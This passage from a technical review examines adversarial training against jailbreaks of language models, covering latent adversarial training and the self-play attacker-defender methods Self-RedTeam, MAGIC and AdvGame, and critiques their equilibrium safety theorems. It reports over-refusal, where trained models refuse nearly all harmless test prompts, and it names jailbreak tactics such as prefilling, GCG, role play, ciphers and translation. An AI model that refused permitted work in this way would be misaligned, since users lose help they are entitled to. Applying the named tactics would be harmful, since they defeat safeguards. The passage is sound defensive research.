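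Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, using a single payoff, L(y) − L(ỹ), which the model minimises and the opponent maximises. This version is zero-sum, but its payoff has no lower bound. L(y) cannot fall below zero, but L(ỹ) grows without limit as the harmful answer becomes less probable. Cutting that answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the payoff by 6.9, and so does every further cut by a factor of a thousand. The payoff therefore continues to reward changes to the model long after it refuses reliably.

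### Projected gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent is the usual way to search for the worst perturbation. For one training example it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Start from a zero or small perturbation δ, add it to the activations, and run the remaining layers.
3. Compute the opponent's payoff and, by backpropagation, its gradient with respect to δ.
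4. Move δ a short distance along the gradient.
5. If the length of δ now exceeds ε, shrink δ to length ε without changing its direction.
6. Return to step 3 for a set number of steps, then hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model answers correctly under it.

The length is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares; the energy of a control signal is also a sum of squares. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples, to keep the perturbations out of irrelevant regions. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's token positions, not the answer's.

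The procedure doesn't guarantee that the opponent finds its maximum payoff. Suppose the payoff is δ − 3δ³ for δ between −1 and 1. Gradient ascent from zero stops at δ = 1/3, where the payoff is about 0.22, but the payoff at δ = −1 is 2. For the linear system, one equation rules out a higher maximum that gradient ascent would miss.

Training against a weak search can leave a classifier vulnerable to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against opponents of different strength, then attacked each classifier with 40 gradient steps. Accuracy under this attack was 42 per cent for the classifier trained against 5-step perturbations, 77 per cent for the one trained against 10 steps, and 97 per cent for the one trained against 40.

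For language models, Assogba and colleagues computed the perturbation in 16 steps, with a norm limit of 6.0 and a learning rate of 0.001. If these were plain gradient steps starting from zero, the perturbation could reach the limit only if the gradients had an average norm of at least 375. With smaller gradients, the 16 steps would keep the perturbation below the limit, and the model would have been trained against a smaller set of attacks than the limit allows.

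The order of moves resembles double-loop training for linear-quadratic games. The convergence proof for that scheme requires the inner loop to reach the best response, which 16 steps on a deep network cannot ensure. Assogba and colleagues also update the weights four times for each round of perturbations.

### Several layers

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four, evenly spaced. For jailbreaks they chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, optimised the four perturbations jointly, and gave each its own norm limit. Assogba and colleagues perturbed the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24. In the notation of the differential game, the state now follows

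xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θₜ) + δₜ,

with δₜ equal to zero except at the chosen layers. The opponent no longer just picks a starting state. It acts repeatedly while the signal passes through the system, as w does in x' = Ax + B₁w + B₂u.

| | H-infinity control | YOPO | Latent training at four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the opponent acts | At every instant | Once, before the first layer | At four layers |
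| What restrains it | A price γ² on energy | A cap on each input value | A separate norm limit at each layer |
| What the payoff counts | Output energy at every instant | Final loss and regularisation | Loss on the answer |
| Form of the opponent's strategy | A rule, w = px/γ² | One perturbation per image | One set of perturbations per example |

Because each layer has its own limit, the opponent cannot perturb one layer less in order to perturb another more, whereas a disturbance player limited only in total energy can concentrate its disturbance at the most damaging moment.

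A more important difference is the form of the strategy. The rule w = px/γ² gives a disturbance for any state, including states the system reaches only because of an unexpected event. Each latent perturbation is a fixed vector computed for one prompt, one pair of answers and the current weights. If a weight update changes the activations at layer 8, the vector stored for layer 16 does not adjust, and the trainer has to run the search again. Training therefore produces thousands of separate attacks but no rule that gives the worst attack for each state.

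### Measured robustness

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent training helps against attacks not used in training. They planted eight trojans in an image classifier, trained it further on clean data with each method, and then tried the trojan triggers and 18 other kinds of attack. They scored each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Against the 18 attacks, latent training improved this area by 68 per cent more than training on perturbed images did. The advantage was also 68 per cent for trojans triggered by a coloured patch, but only 1.5 per cent for those triggered by a natural feature of the image.

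For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, latent training outperformed embedding-space training by about 1 per cent. In language models, Casper and colleagues found that, in some configurations, embedding-space or latent training made a model more responsive to its trojan. Training against perturbations within the norm limit did not guarantee protection against the trojans, which were not among the attacks used in training.

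Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks directly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests, either with refusal training alone or with embedding and latent perturbations added. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for each trained version.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
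|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR: another model keeps rewriting the prompt | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling: the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt: gradient-guided search for tokens | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG: a different gradient-guided search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot: a long series of example exchanges, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

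The perturbations lowered every attack success rate that refusal training had left above zero. This matters most for PAIR, because refusal training alone had made the model more vulnerable to it. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the latent and embedding perturbations. The automatic grader was also unreliable. After checking by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers it marked as successful attacks were false positives.

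Latent adversarial training used nine times as much computation as refusal training. R2D2, an earlier method that trains against text suffixes found by GCG, used 6,558 times as much on Llama-2-7B. Searching over vectors takes far less computation than searching over tokens, which explains much of the appeal of latent adversarial training.

Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that still jailbroke the Llama-3 model.

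### The cost for ordinary requests

A robustly trained language model can do worse on ordinary requests, just as an H-infinity controller can do worse when there are no disturbances. Sheshadri and colleagues report a small loss for their Llama-3 model, whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. The model still answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests.

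Two later teams measured much larger losses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared latent adversarial training with their own method, Self-RedTeam, which trains one model as both attacker and defender. They used XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After latent adversarial training, the share of these prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 0.924 to 0.004, or a single prompt, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 0.948 to 0.552. Both models almost stopped giving harmful answers, but a model can achieve that simply by refusing nearly every prompt.

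Assogba and colleagues tested four models with twelve jailbreak templates. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about form, such as a length limit. A judge scores fluency from the model's answers to harmful requests. Each cell gives the score before and after latent adversarial training.

| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
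|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

Both teams were promoting a competing defence, so they had less reason to tune latent training. Assogba and colleagues propose steering, which adds a correction to the activations while the model runs. They report that steering matched the safety of latent training on Llama-3.1-8B with much less damage, though latent training reached higher peak safety on the other three models. Still, the two teams used different tests, and both found severe damage to Llama-3.1-8B and much milder damage to Qwen2.5-7B.

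The gap between these figures and the original ones probably has several causes. GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in the original test to match the style of the harmful ones, while people wrote the XSTest prompts specifically to catch needless refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on ordinary conversations alongside the attacks, and for Llama-3 they added a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on those conversations close to the original model's. The payoff given by Assogba and colleagues has no such term, so nothing in it stops the model from drifting as it makes harmful answers ever less likely.

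The norm limit may also matter, because activations differ in scale between models. A perturbation of length 6.0 may be a strong disturbance in Llama and a weak one in Qwen. This would fit the results for Qwen, which lost the least and also gained the least safety. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values in every experiment. Latent adversarial training has no equivalent of the Riccati equation to show in advance which limits are achievable, so a trainer learns that a limit was too large only when the model stops being useful.

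### What a gain bound would require

A network's counterpart of the gain is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

‖output(x + δ) − output(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

holds for all inputs and perturbations in a chosen set. Projected gradient ascent can only give a lower bound on K.

The simplest upper bound on a model's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each adds to its input an update with a constant of 0.5. Each layer then multiplies a difference by at most 1.5, and the whole model multiplies it by at most 1.5³², or about 430,000. A perturbation of length 6.0 could therefore change the output by up to 2.6 million under this bound. The bound is valid but useless in practice, because it assumes that the difference leaving each layer points in the direction the next layer amplifies most.

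Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. Attention also makes it difficult to bound how much a small change in the activations can grow. Take three tokens whose single activations are 0, a and −a. Attention replaces the first activation with a weighted average of all three, and the weights depend on products between the first activation and the others. If the first activation moves slightly away from 0, the average changes by about (1 + 2a²)/3 times as much. This factor is 1 for a = 1 but 67 for a = 10, so no finite constant can bound it unless the activations are limited. Transformers normalise the activations that enter each attention layer, which makes a finite constant possible, but the product of the constants over all layers is still enormous.

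Automatic checkers like the one Junnarkar and colleagues used give tighter bounds, but they are slow even for a small control loop, and a language model has thousands of activations per token.

Even a tight bound over a ball of activations would have to be connected to changes in the text. A latent perturbation has one vector per token of a given prompt. An attacker who inserts a sentence adds tokens, so the distance between the original and new activations is undefined until someone decides which tokens to compare.

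Assogba and colleagues made one such comparison by recording a model's activations on the words of a harmful request, with and without a jailbreak template around them. They compared the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. All 25 of the features they ranked highest in Llama-3.1-8B were weaker inside the template, and 19 were never active there. The top feature's average activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7.

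The researchers chose these features because the template shifted them consistently, so the figures overstate the typical change. Feature values also do not translate directly into an L2 norm. But the figures show that surrounding text can switch off parts of how a model represents an unchanged request. A certificate for all perturbations up to length 6.0 would cover such a prompt only if a second proof showed that the prompt moves the activations by no more than 6.0.

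## Self-RedTeam and MAGIC: zero-sum games with a safety theorem

An attacker that writes prompts tries only inputs that a real user could send, so nobody has to translate its attacks from activations back into text. Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, June 2025) trains a defender against such an attacker. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) does the same with separate models for the two players. Both teams prove that at an equilibrium of their game, the defender answers every prompt safely. Such a guarantee would be the closest counterpart in text to the H-infinity bound, which holds for every disturbance.

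Both teams took their theory from economics and mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite Nash's 1950 paper on equilibrium points and von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Wen and colleagues use a refinement of Nash equilibrium for games where one player moves first. Neither paper cites work on H-infinity control or robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Anything these methods share with the control game therefore comes from the general mathematics of zero-sum games.

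### A forerunner with a convergence theorem

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, had already trained two separate language models against each other. They drew on earlier work about agents that learn by competing, and they compare the attacker to a tutor who looks for a student's weak points. Their objective is

max over π, min over μ of E[r(x, y) − R(x)],

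where the attacker μ writes a prompt x and the defender π gives an answer y. The reward r is a classifier's estimate that the answer is safe. The diversity reward R is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The attacker can therefore lower the payoff by drawing out an unsafe answer or by writing something new. In each round, both players train against the other's previous version, and a KL penalty keeps each close to its own previous version.

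Zheng and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure approaches a Nash equilibrium. They measure the distance by the Nash gap, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response. After T rounds the gap is at most a constant divided by √T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. The proof assumes that each player finds its exact optimum in every round. The bound applies to the average of all T versions of each player, but the practical algorithm returns the last version. To use the average defender, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each prompt. The proof also treats R as fixed, although in practice it changes as the attacker writes more prompts.

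This theorem concerns reaching an equilibrium and does not establish whether the defender is safe there. Liu and colleagues prove what an equilibrium would guarantee, but not that training reaches one.

### One model in two roles

Self-RedTeam starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. One harmful request is for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is for a program that reads public ones. Half the requests go straight to the defender. The attacker rewrites the other half, disguising harmful requests and making harmless ones look suspicious. The attacker and defender each write reasoning that the other never sees, and then a public prompt or answer.

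A classifier called WildGuard predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward is as follows, where h is the value of harmlessness and f is the value of refusing correctly.

| Prompt | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful | −h − f |
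| Harmless | Harmless and not a refusal | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful | −h + f |

The attacker receives the negative of this amount, so it gains from needless refusals as well as from harmful answers. Two other rewards are outside the zero-sum game. Both roles receive one for separating reasoning from answer in the required format, and the attacker receives the other if its rewritten prompt stays in the same category as the seed prompt, harmful or harmless.

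Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the model and draw a batch of seeds.
2. Let the copy rewrite prompts as attacker and answer them as defender.
3. Compute each role's reward from WildGuard's labels and subtract a KL penalty with weight 0.01 for departing from the initial model.
4. Rescale the results separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical when one model learns from opposite rewards.
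5. Update the shared weights on a mixture of both roles' text.

Training stops after 200 steps. In the recommended version, each update also includes ordinary fine-tuning on the initial model's answers to harmless requests, because training on the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

A single set of weights needs less memory than two models, but it fits the definition of a saddle point poorly because any update to shared weights can change both players. Suppose one number θ sets the behaviour of both, and the defender does best at θ = 1 and the attacker at θ = −1. If both objectives have equal influence, training settles at 0, where each player would still gain by changing its own behaviour alone. A language model can behave differently under different role instructions, so the conflict is milder in practice, but it doesn't disappear. During the second half of training on Llama-3.1-8B,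 the attacker refused to write 25 per cent of the requested prompts, while Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11 per cent.

### The theorem and its proof

For the theorem, Liu and colleagues simplify the payoff. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal earns 0. The attacker tries to minimize the defender's average payoff, and the defender tries to maximize it. Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt earns at least 0, so it is safe.

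The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium there is a prompt y₀ to which the defender gives an unsafe answer.

1. An attacker that always sends y₀ would bring the payoff down to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the equilibrium payoff must already be −1.
3. A defender that refuses every prompt would earn at least 0 against any attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to constant refusal, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

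The argument is correct for this game. Its second step requires that the attacker can send any prompt, including the same one every time, and its third requires that the defender can refuse everything. Unlike the linear control game, this game needs no penalty on the opponent, because the defender can lose at most 1 in any exchange. But the theorem does not measure damage per unit of attack.

Wen and colleagues point out a gap in the proof when the defender randomizes its answers. In that case, the proof shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the equilibrium payoff is 0, and the attacker never sends a certain prompt that the defender would answer excellently half the time and harmfully the other half, for an average reward of 0. The attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt. Changing the defender's answers to it wouldn't raise the defender's payoff,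 because the prompt is never sent. The pair is therefore still in equilibrium, even though half the defender's answers to that prompt would be harmful.

Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about an equilibrium, "not a guarantee of convergence to one", and acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

### Restricting the players

The rewards for format and for staying in the seed's category are not part of the zero-sum payoff. To apply Theorem 1 to the training procedure, Liu and colleagues reinterpret these rewards as restrictions on the players' strategies. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged.

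The proof does not work under these restrictions because they exclude both strategies it uses. The defender can't refuse everything, since that would include harmless requests, and the attacker can't always send the same harmful prompt, since it must also write harmless ones.

Without these strategies the conclusion can fail. Suppose 60 per cent of the prompts must be harmless and the only defenders available are two fixed models. The first complies with everything, earning 1 on harmless prompts and −1 on harmful ones, for an average of 0.2. The second refuses harmful prompts but gives safe, useless answers to harmless ones, so it earns 0 on both. No attacker can push the first model's average below 0.2, so it is the best response to any attacker. This game therefore has an equilibrium in which the defender complies with every harmful request.

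One further assumption repairs the proof. For every defender in the permitted set, the set must also contain a selective version that refuses harmful prompts, replaces any harmful answer to a harmless prompt with a harmless one, and otherwise behaves the same. Suppose the defender answers a harmful prompt y₀ unsafely at equilibrium. The attacker can send y₀ for every harmful seed and leave its harmless prompts unchanged. Since the attacker cannot gain from this change, the defender must already earn −1 on every harmful seed. The selective defender would earn at least 0 on those seeds and no less than the original defender on the rest, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same reasoning covers harmful answers to harmless prompts. The repaired guarantee covers only prompts that a permitted attacker can send.

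The extra assumption holds if the defender can be any rule that assigns answers to prompts, because such a rule can change one answer and keep the others. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing one answer can change others. For example, training it to refuse more harmful prompts often makes it refuse more harmless ones, as the results for latent adversarial training showed.

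Liu and colleagues could also drop the ban on refusing harmless requests, since the reward table already penalises such refusals. A defender that always refuses would then receive a reward of h + f or h − f. If f is no larger than h, neither reward is negative, so the third step of the original proof holds again.

### MAGIC and the best response to every prompt

Wen and colleagues treat the exchange as a sequential game, in which the defender sees the prompt before it answers. They replace Nash equilibrium with subgame perfect equilibrium, which has two conditions:

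- for every possible prompt, the defender's answers achieve the highest expected reward available for that prompt;
- the attacker's prompts achieve its highest expected reward, given how this defender responds.

The first condition applies to prompts that the attacker never sends, which closes the gap left by random answers. The theorem assumes that every prompt has a fallback answer, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. It concludes that the reward is at least 0 for every answer the defender might give, not just on average.

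The proof treats each prompt separately. Let M be the highest reward that any answer to the prompt can earn. The fallback earns at least 0, so M is at least 0. The defender could earn M by always giving the best answer, so a best response must average M. It can do so only if every answer it gives with positive probability earns M. Those answers therefore earn at least 0, so they are safe.

The proof uses only the first condition, so it would still work if the prompts came from a random text generator or from an attacker with different goals. By definition, the equilibrium defender already gives only the highest-scoring answers to every prompt. The theorem's contribution is to show that these answers are safe whenever a safe answer exists.

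The H-infinity bound also needs only one of the two saddle inequalities, but in H-infinity control a certificate proves that the controller satisfies it. Wen and colleagues offer no such check for a trained defender, and examining every prompt is impossible. The condition is also too strict for a language model that samples its answers. Such a model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so harmful text can become extremely unlikely but not impossible.

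Wen and colleagues' rewards satisfy the theorem's assumption. They are the values in the table above with h = 1 and f = 0.5, so a refusal earns at least 0.5 and any harmful answer earns at most −0.5. One detail of the formula could still encourage needless refusals. Whether a refusal counts as correct depends on the original seed, which the defender doesn't see, and the attacker earns nothing for preserving the seed's meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender earns 1.5 for refusing and only 0.5 for answering.

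### How MAGIC approximates the equilibrium

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximated it by alternating updates. Because Llama-3.1-8B often refused to write attacks, they first fine-tuned the attacker on 8,800 adversarial prompts that cover 20 rewriting strategies, including role play, appeals to authority, ciphers and translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro supplied the reasoning that leads from each plain request to its rewritten form. The fine-tuning data also included 20,000 harmless requests and suspicious-looking versions of them.

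The defender then trains for 15 steps against a frozen attacker, the attacker trains for 15 steps against a frozen defender, and the cycle repeats. The reward comes from Qwen3Guard, a classifier similar to WildGuard. Answers it labels "controversial" count as harmful. Unlike Self-RedTeam, MAGIC sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero.

For each prompt, the defender writes four answers, and the update compares each answer's reward with the average of the four. If three refusals earn 1.5 each and one harmful answer earns −1.5, the average is 0.75, so the update makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answer less likely. If all four earn the same reward, that prompt contributes nothing. When a defender answers a prompt harmfully once in a hundred times, a group of four contains a harmful answer only about 4 per cent of the time, so training rarely samples these failures, which the theorem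 rules out at equilibrium.

### Attack success after training

During Self-RedTeam's training, the share of games in which the defender gives a harmless answer settles near 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training approaches the safe region their theorem describes. But that share measures performance only against the attacker trained alongside the defender, and other attackers succeed far more often. The table shows attack success rates before and after training. X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns, PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, and AutoDAN evolves prompts through selection and mutation.

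| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

The theorem only partly covers X-Teaming, since the game has only one turn. The test also used just 50 harmful requests, so the fall from 76 to 66 per cent is a difference of about five requests. PAIR and AutoDAN attack with single prompts, which the theorem covers.

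WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied the seeds, also contains disguised harmful prompts that Liu and colleagues kept for testing. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 74.2 per cent of these harmfully before training and 37.2 per cent afterwards. At an equilibrium this figure would be zero, because otherwise the attacker could switch to a prompt that works. The trained pair was therefore not at an equilibrium, even though the defender won almost all of its training games.

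Wen and colleagues report larger reductions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1 to 19.8 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent for Self-RedTeam on the same test. On WildGuardTest, another collection of disguised harmful prompts, the rate fell from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent. The trained model still answered 96.8 per cent of harmless prompts that look like attacks. But X-Teaming succeeded at least once on 85.4 per cent of 158 harmful requests when given ten attempts at each, down from 94.9 per cent.

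The choice of judge also affects the results. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0 per cent of the model's answers as harmful before MAGIC training and 1.9 per cent afterwards. GPT-4o rated 25.6 per cent as harmful before training and 13.4 per cent afterwards, seven times Qwen3Guard's figure. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's more fine-grained scoring. The model may also have learned to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard rates as safe. Overfitting to Qwen3Guard cannot be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam, whose standard version trains with WildGuard, shows a similar gap between the judges (4.7 against 19.4 per cent). In either case, both theorems guarantee safety only as the training judge scores it.

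Liu and colleagues tested this concern by having other judges grade the answers. Self-RedTeam still lowered attack success, and a model trained with Qwen3Guard still improved when WildGuard graded it. The gains are therefore real, though their size depends on the judge.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

Both theorems assume an attacker that adapts, so a natural comparison is a defender trained without one. Liu and colleagues trained such defenders with the same rewards. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B. "Tuning" means the additional fine-tuning on ordinary answers. HarmBench here means a set of 1,500 attacks written in advance for other models. AlpacaEval 2 is the share of answers that a judge prefers to a GPT-4 model's.

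| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with tuning | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with tuning | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

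Self-play produced the safer model here, but that model also needlessly refused a few more requests. The advantage is less consistent for other models. With tuning, self-play did better than defender-only training on only two of nine safety measures for Llama-3.1-8B and three of nine for Qwen2.5-7B. In every model, though, it lowered attack success on WildJailbreak and on the disguised prompts in WildGuardTest.

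Self-play also differs from the defender-only baseline in more than adaptation. The baseline model apparently trained only on plain requests, while the self-play model also trained on disguised ones. Self-play used 50 per cent more training examples and, without tuning, took 44 to 48 per cent more time. A better test of adaptation would compare self-play with a defender trained against an attacker that rewrites prompts but never learns.

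Wen and colleagues ran that test, and the learning attacker did not make the defender safer on most measures. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B include one defender trained without an attacker, one trained against a frozen attacker, and one trained together with an attacker that had no preliminary fine-tuning.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
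|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker | 2.4% or 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker without fine-tuning | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

*MAGIC* gives different first entries for the defender without an attacker in its main text and appendix. The frozen attacker produced a safer model than full MAGIC on eight of nine measures for Qwen and seven of nine for Llama-3.1-8B. Full MAGIC instead reduced needless refusals and preserved the quality of ordinary answers.

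The refusal reward is a plausible explanation. An attacker that learns can earn reward by making harmless prompts look dangerous, so the defender must learn to recognise that they are harmless. A frozen attacker doesn't adjust its prompts to provoke refusals, so the defender can become overcautious without losing much reward. Co-training therefore seems to have mainly improved the usefulness of Wen and colleagues' defender, while their theorem concerns safety.

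The two studies also differ on whether hidden reasoning reduces refusals of harmless requests. In Self-RedTeam, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by self-play answered 85 per cent of suspicious-looking harmless prompts with hidden reasoning, but only 53 per cent without it. Wen and colleagues found that requiring the defender to reason made it refuse more harmless requests, so in MAGIC only the attacker reasons.

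### How strong are the trained attackers?

The theorems assume an attacker that can find any weakness, so the range of the trained attacker's prompts matters. Liu and colleagues compared their self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort about 250 prompts from each into 35 known jailbreak tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one of these tactics, placing the request in a detailed story, in 86.3 per cent of its prompts. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8 per cent of its prompts.

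They summarise this spread as an effective number of tactics, which would be 35 if the attacker used all of them equally. It was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the other attacker. Training against a defender that keeps changing evidently stops the attacker from relying on one successful tactic. But five of the 35 tactics account for 99 per cent of the self-play attacker's prompts, so the defender trained on few examples of the other 30.

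Wen and colleagues argue that diversity alone doesn't show that an attacker is effective, and they measure success against different defenders. Their trained attacker combined tactics it had first learned separately, for example by attributing a request to a conspiracy theorist and then translating it into French. It rewrote each of 600 harmful requests once. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 58.0 per cent of them, compared with 37.3 per cent for an untrained attacker. Against Gemini-2.5-Flash, which wasn't used in training, the trained attacker succeeded on 31.3 per cent and the untrained one on 24.7 per cent.

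The trained attacker succeeded on 9.0 per cent of requests against the defender trained alongside it, while the untrained attacker succeeded on 10.5 per cent against the same defender. The difference is only nine requests and may be chance, but training had given the attacker no visible advantage over this defender. Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders saved at different stages against each other, and conclude that the game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. Stable results between two learners do not establish an equilibrium, because that also requires that no other attacker could do better.

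Other attackers succeeded much more often against the same defender. TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten prompts, succeeded on 35.6 per cent of HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-turbo, which builds a library of strategies as it attacks, succeeded on 54.7 per cent. These methods make many attempts at each request, while MAGIC's attacker made one, and the tests used different requests. But a best response could include any prompt that such a search finds, so the trained attacker was probably far from a best response.

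## AdvGame: separate players whose rewards are not opposite

In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), presented at ICML 2026, Paulus and colleagues at Meta argue that this rule gives the attacker the wrong aim. Their method, AdvGame, rewards each player for its own goal, and the two goals are not exact opposites. The game therefore has no single payoff that one player maximizes and the other minimizes, so it has no saddle point, though it can still have a Nash equilibrium.

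AdvGame trains two separate models, as Wen and colleagues did. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, since Self-RedTeam's shared model became safer. But separate weights avoid the conflict between attacking and defending.

### Two coupled objectives

Each exchange starts from a plain request s, the seed, and its category c, harmful or harmless. The attacker ρ sees both and rewrites the seed as a prompt x. The defender π sees only x and gives an answer y. The players solve

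max over ρ of E[R_A(c, s, x, y) − β log(ρ(x|c, s)/ρ₀(x|c, s))],

max over π of E[R_D(c, s, x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))],

where R_A and R_D are the two rewards, ρ₀ and π₀ are the reference models, and β is 0.1. The attacker's prompts determine what the defender practises on, and the defender's answers determine what the attacker earns.

The defender's KL penalty is standard in language-model training. The reason for the attacker's penalty is less obvious, because nobody will use the attacker as a chatbot and a wider search for attacks should make the defender more robust. Paulus and colleagues justify it by arguing that nobody can search all token sequences. The penalty discourages strange prompts and keeps the attacker within text that people can read.

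### An attacker that profits from gibberish

A judge model compares pairs of answers. For a harmless seed, it picks the more compliant and useful answer. For a harmful seed, it picks the one that better deflects the request, for instance by offering safe related information. A zero-sum attacker would receive the opposite of the defender's reward, so it could succeed on every seed by making the defender write nonsense, which neither complies nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues expect such an attacker to settle on this strategy and never learn to draw out harmful answers.

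AdvGame therefore swaps the criteria. The attacker gets a higher reward for a compliant answer to a harmful seed or a deflection of a harmless one. The table gives illustrative scores from 0 to 10 for three answers to a harmful seed.

| Answer | Deflection (defender's reward) | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and informative | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
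| Harmful | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker is indifferent between gibberish and a harmful answer, whereas the AdvGame attacker gains only from the harmful one.

This objection applies to a zero-sum game with AdvGame's judge, but only weakly to Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam's rewards come from the classifier WildGuard, which would presumably label a gibberish answer as harmless and not a refusal. On a harmless seed, the defender would then receive its full reward, so the attacker would gain nothing. On a harmful seed, the attacker would gain more from gibberish than from a refusal, but less than from a harmful answer.

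Without opposite rewards, however, the defender's equilibrium reward is no longer a worst case. Suppose a trained defender averages a reward of 8 on prompt A, which occasionally draws out a harmful detail, and 3 on prompt B, which often confuses it. The AdvGame attacker prefers A, so the defender gets 8 at equilibrium. Someone who wants to disrupt the service can send B and reduce the reward to 3. A zero-sum attacker would have chosen B, so the equilibrium reward would be 3 and no attacker could reduce it further. The failures that AdvGame's attacker ignores are mostly nonsense, though, rather than harm.

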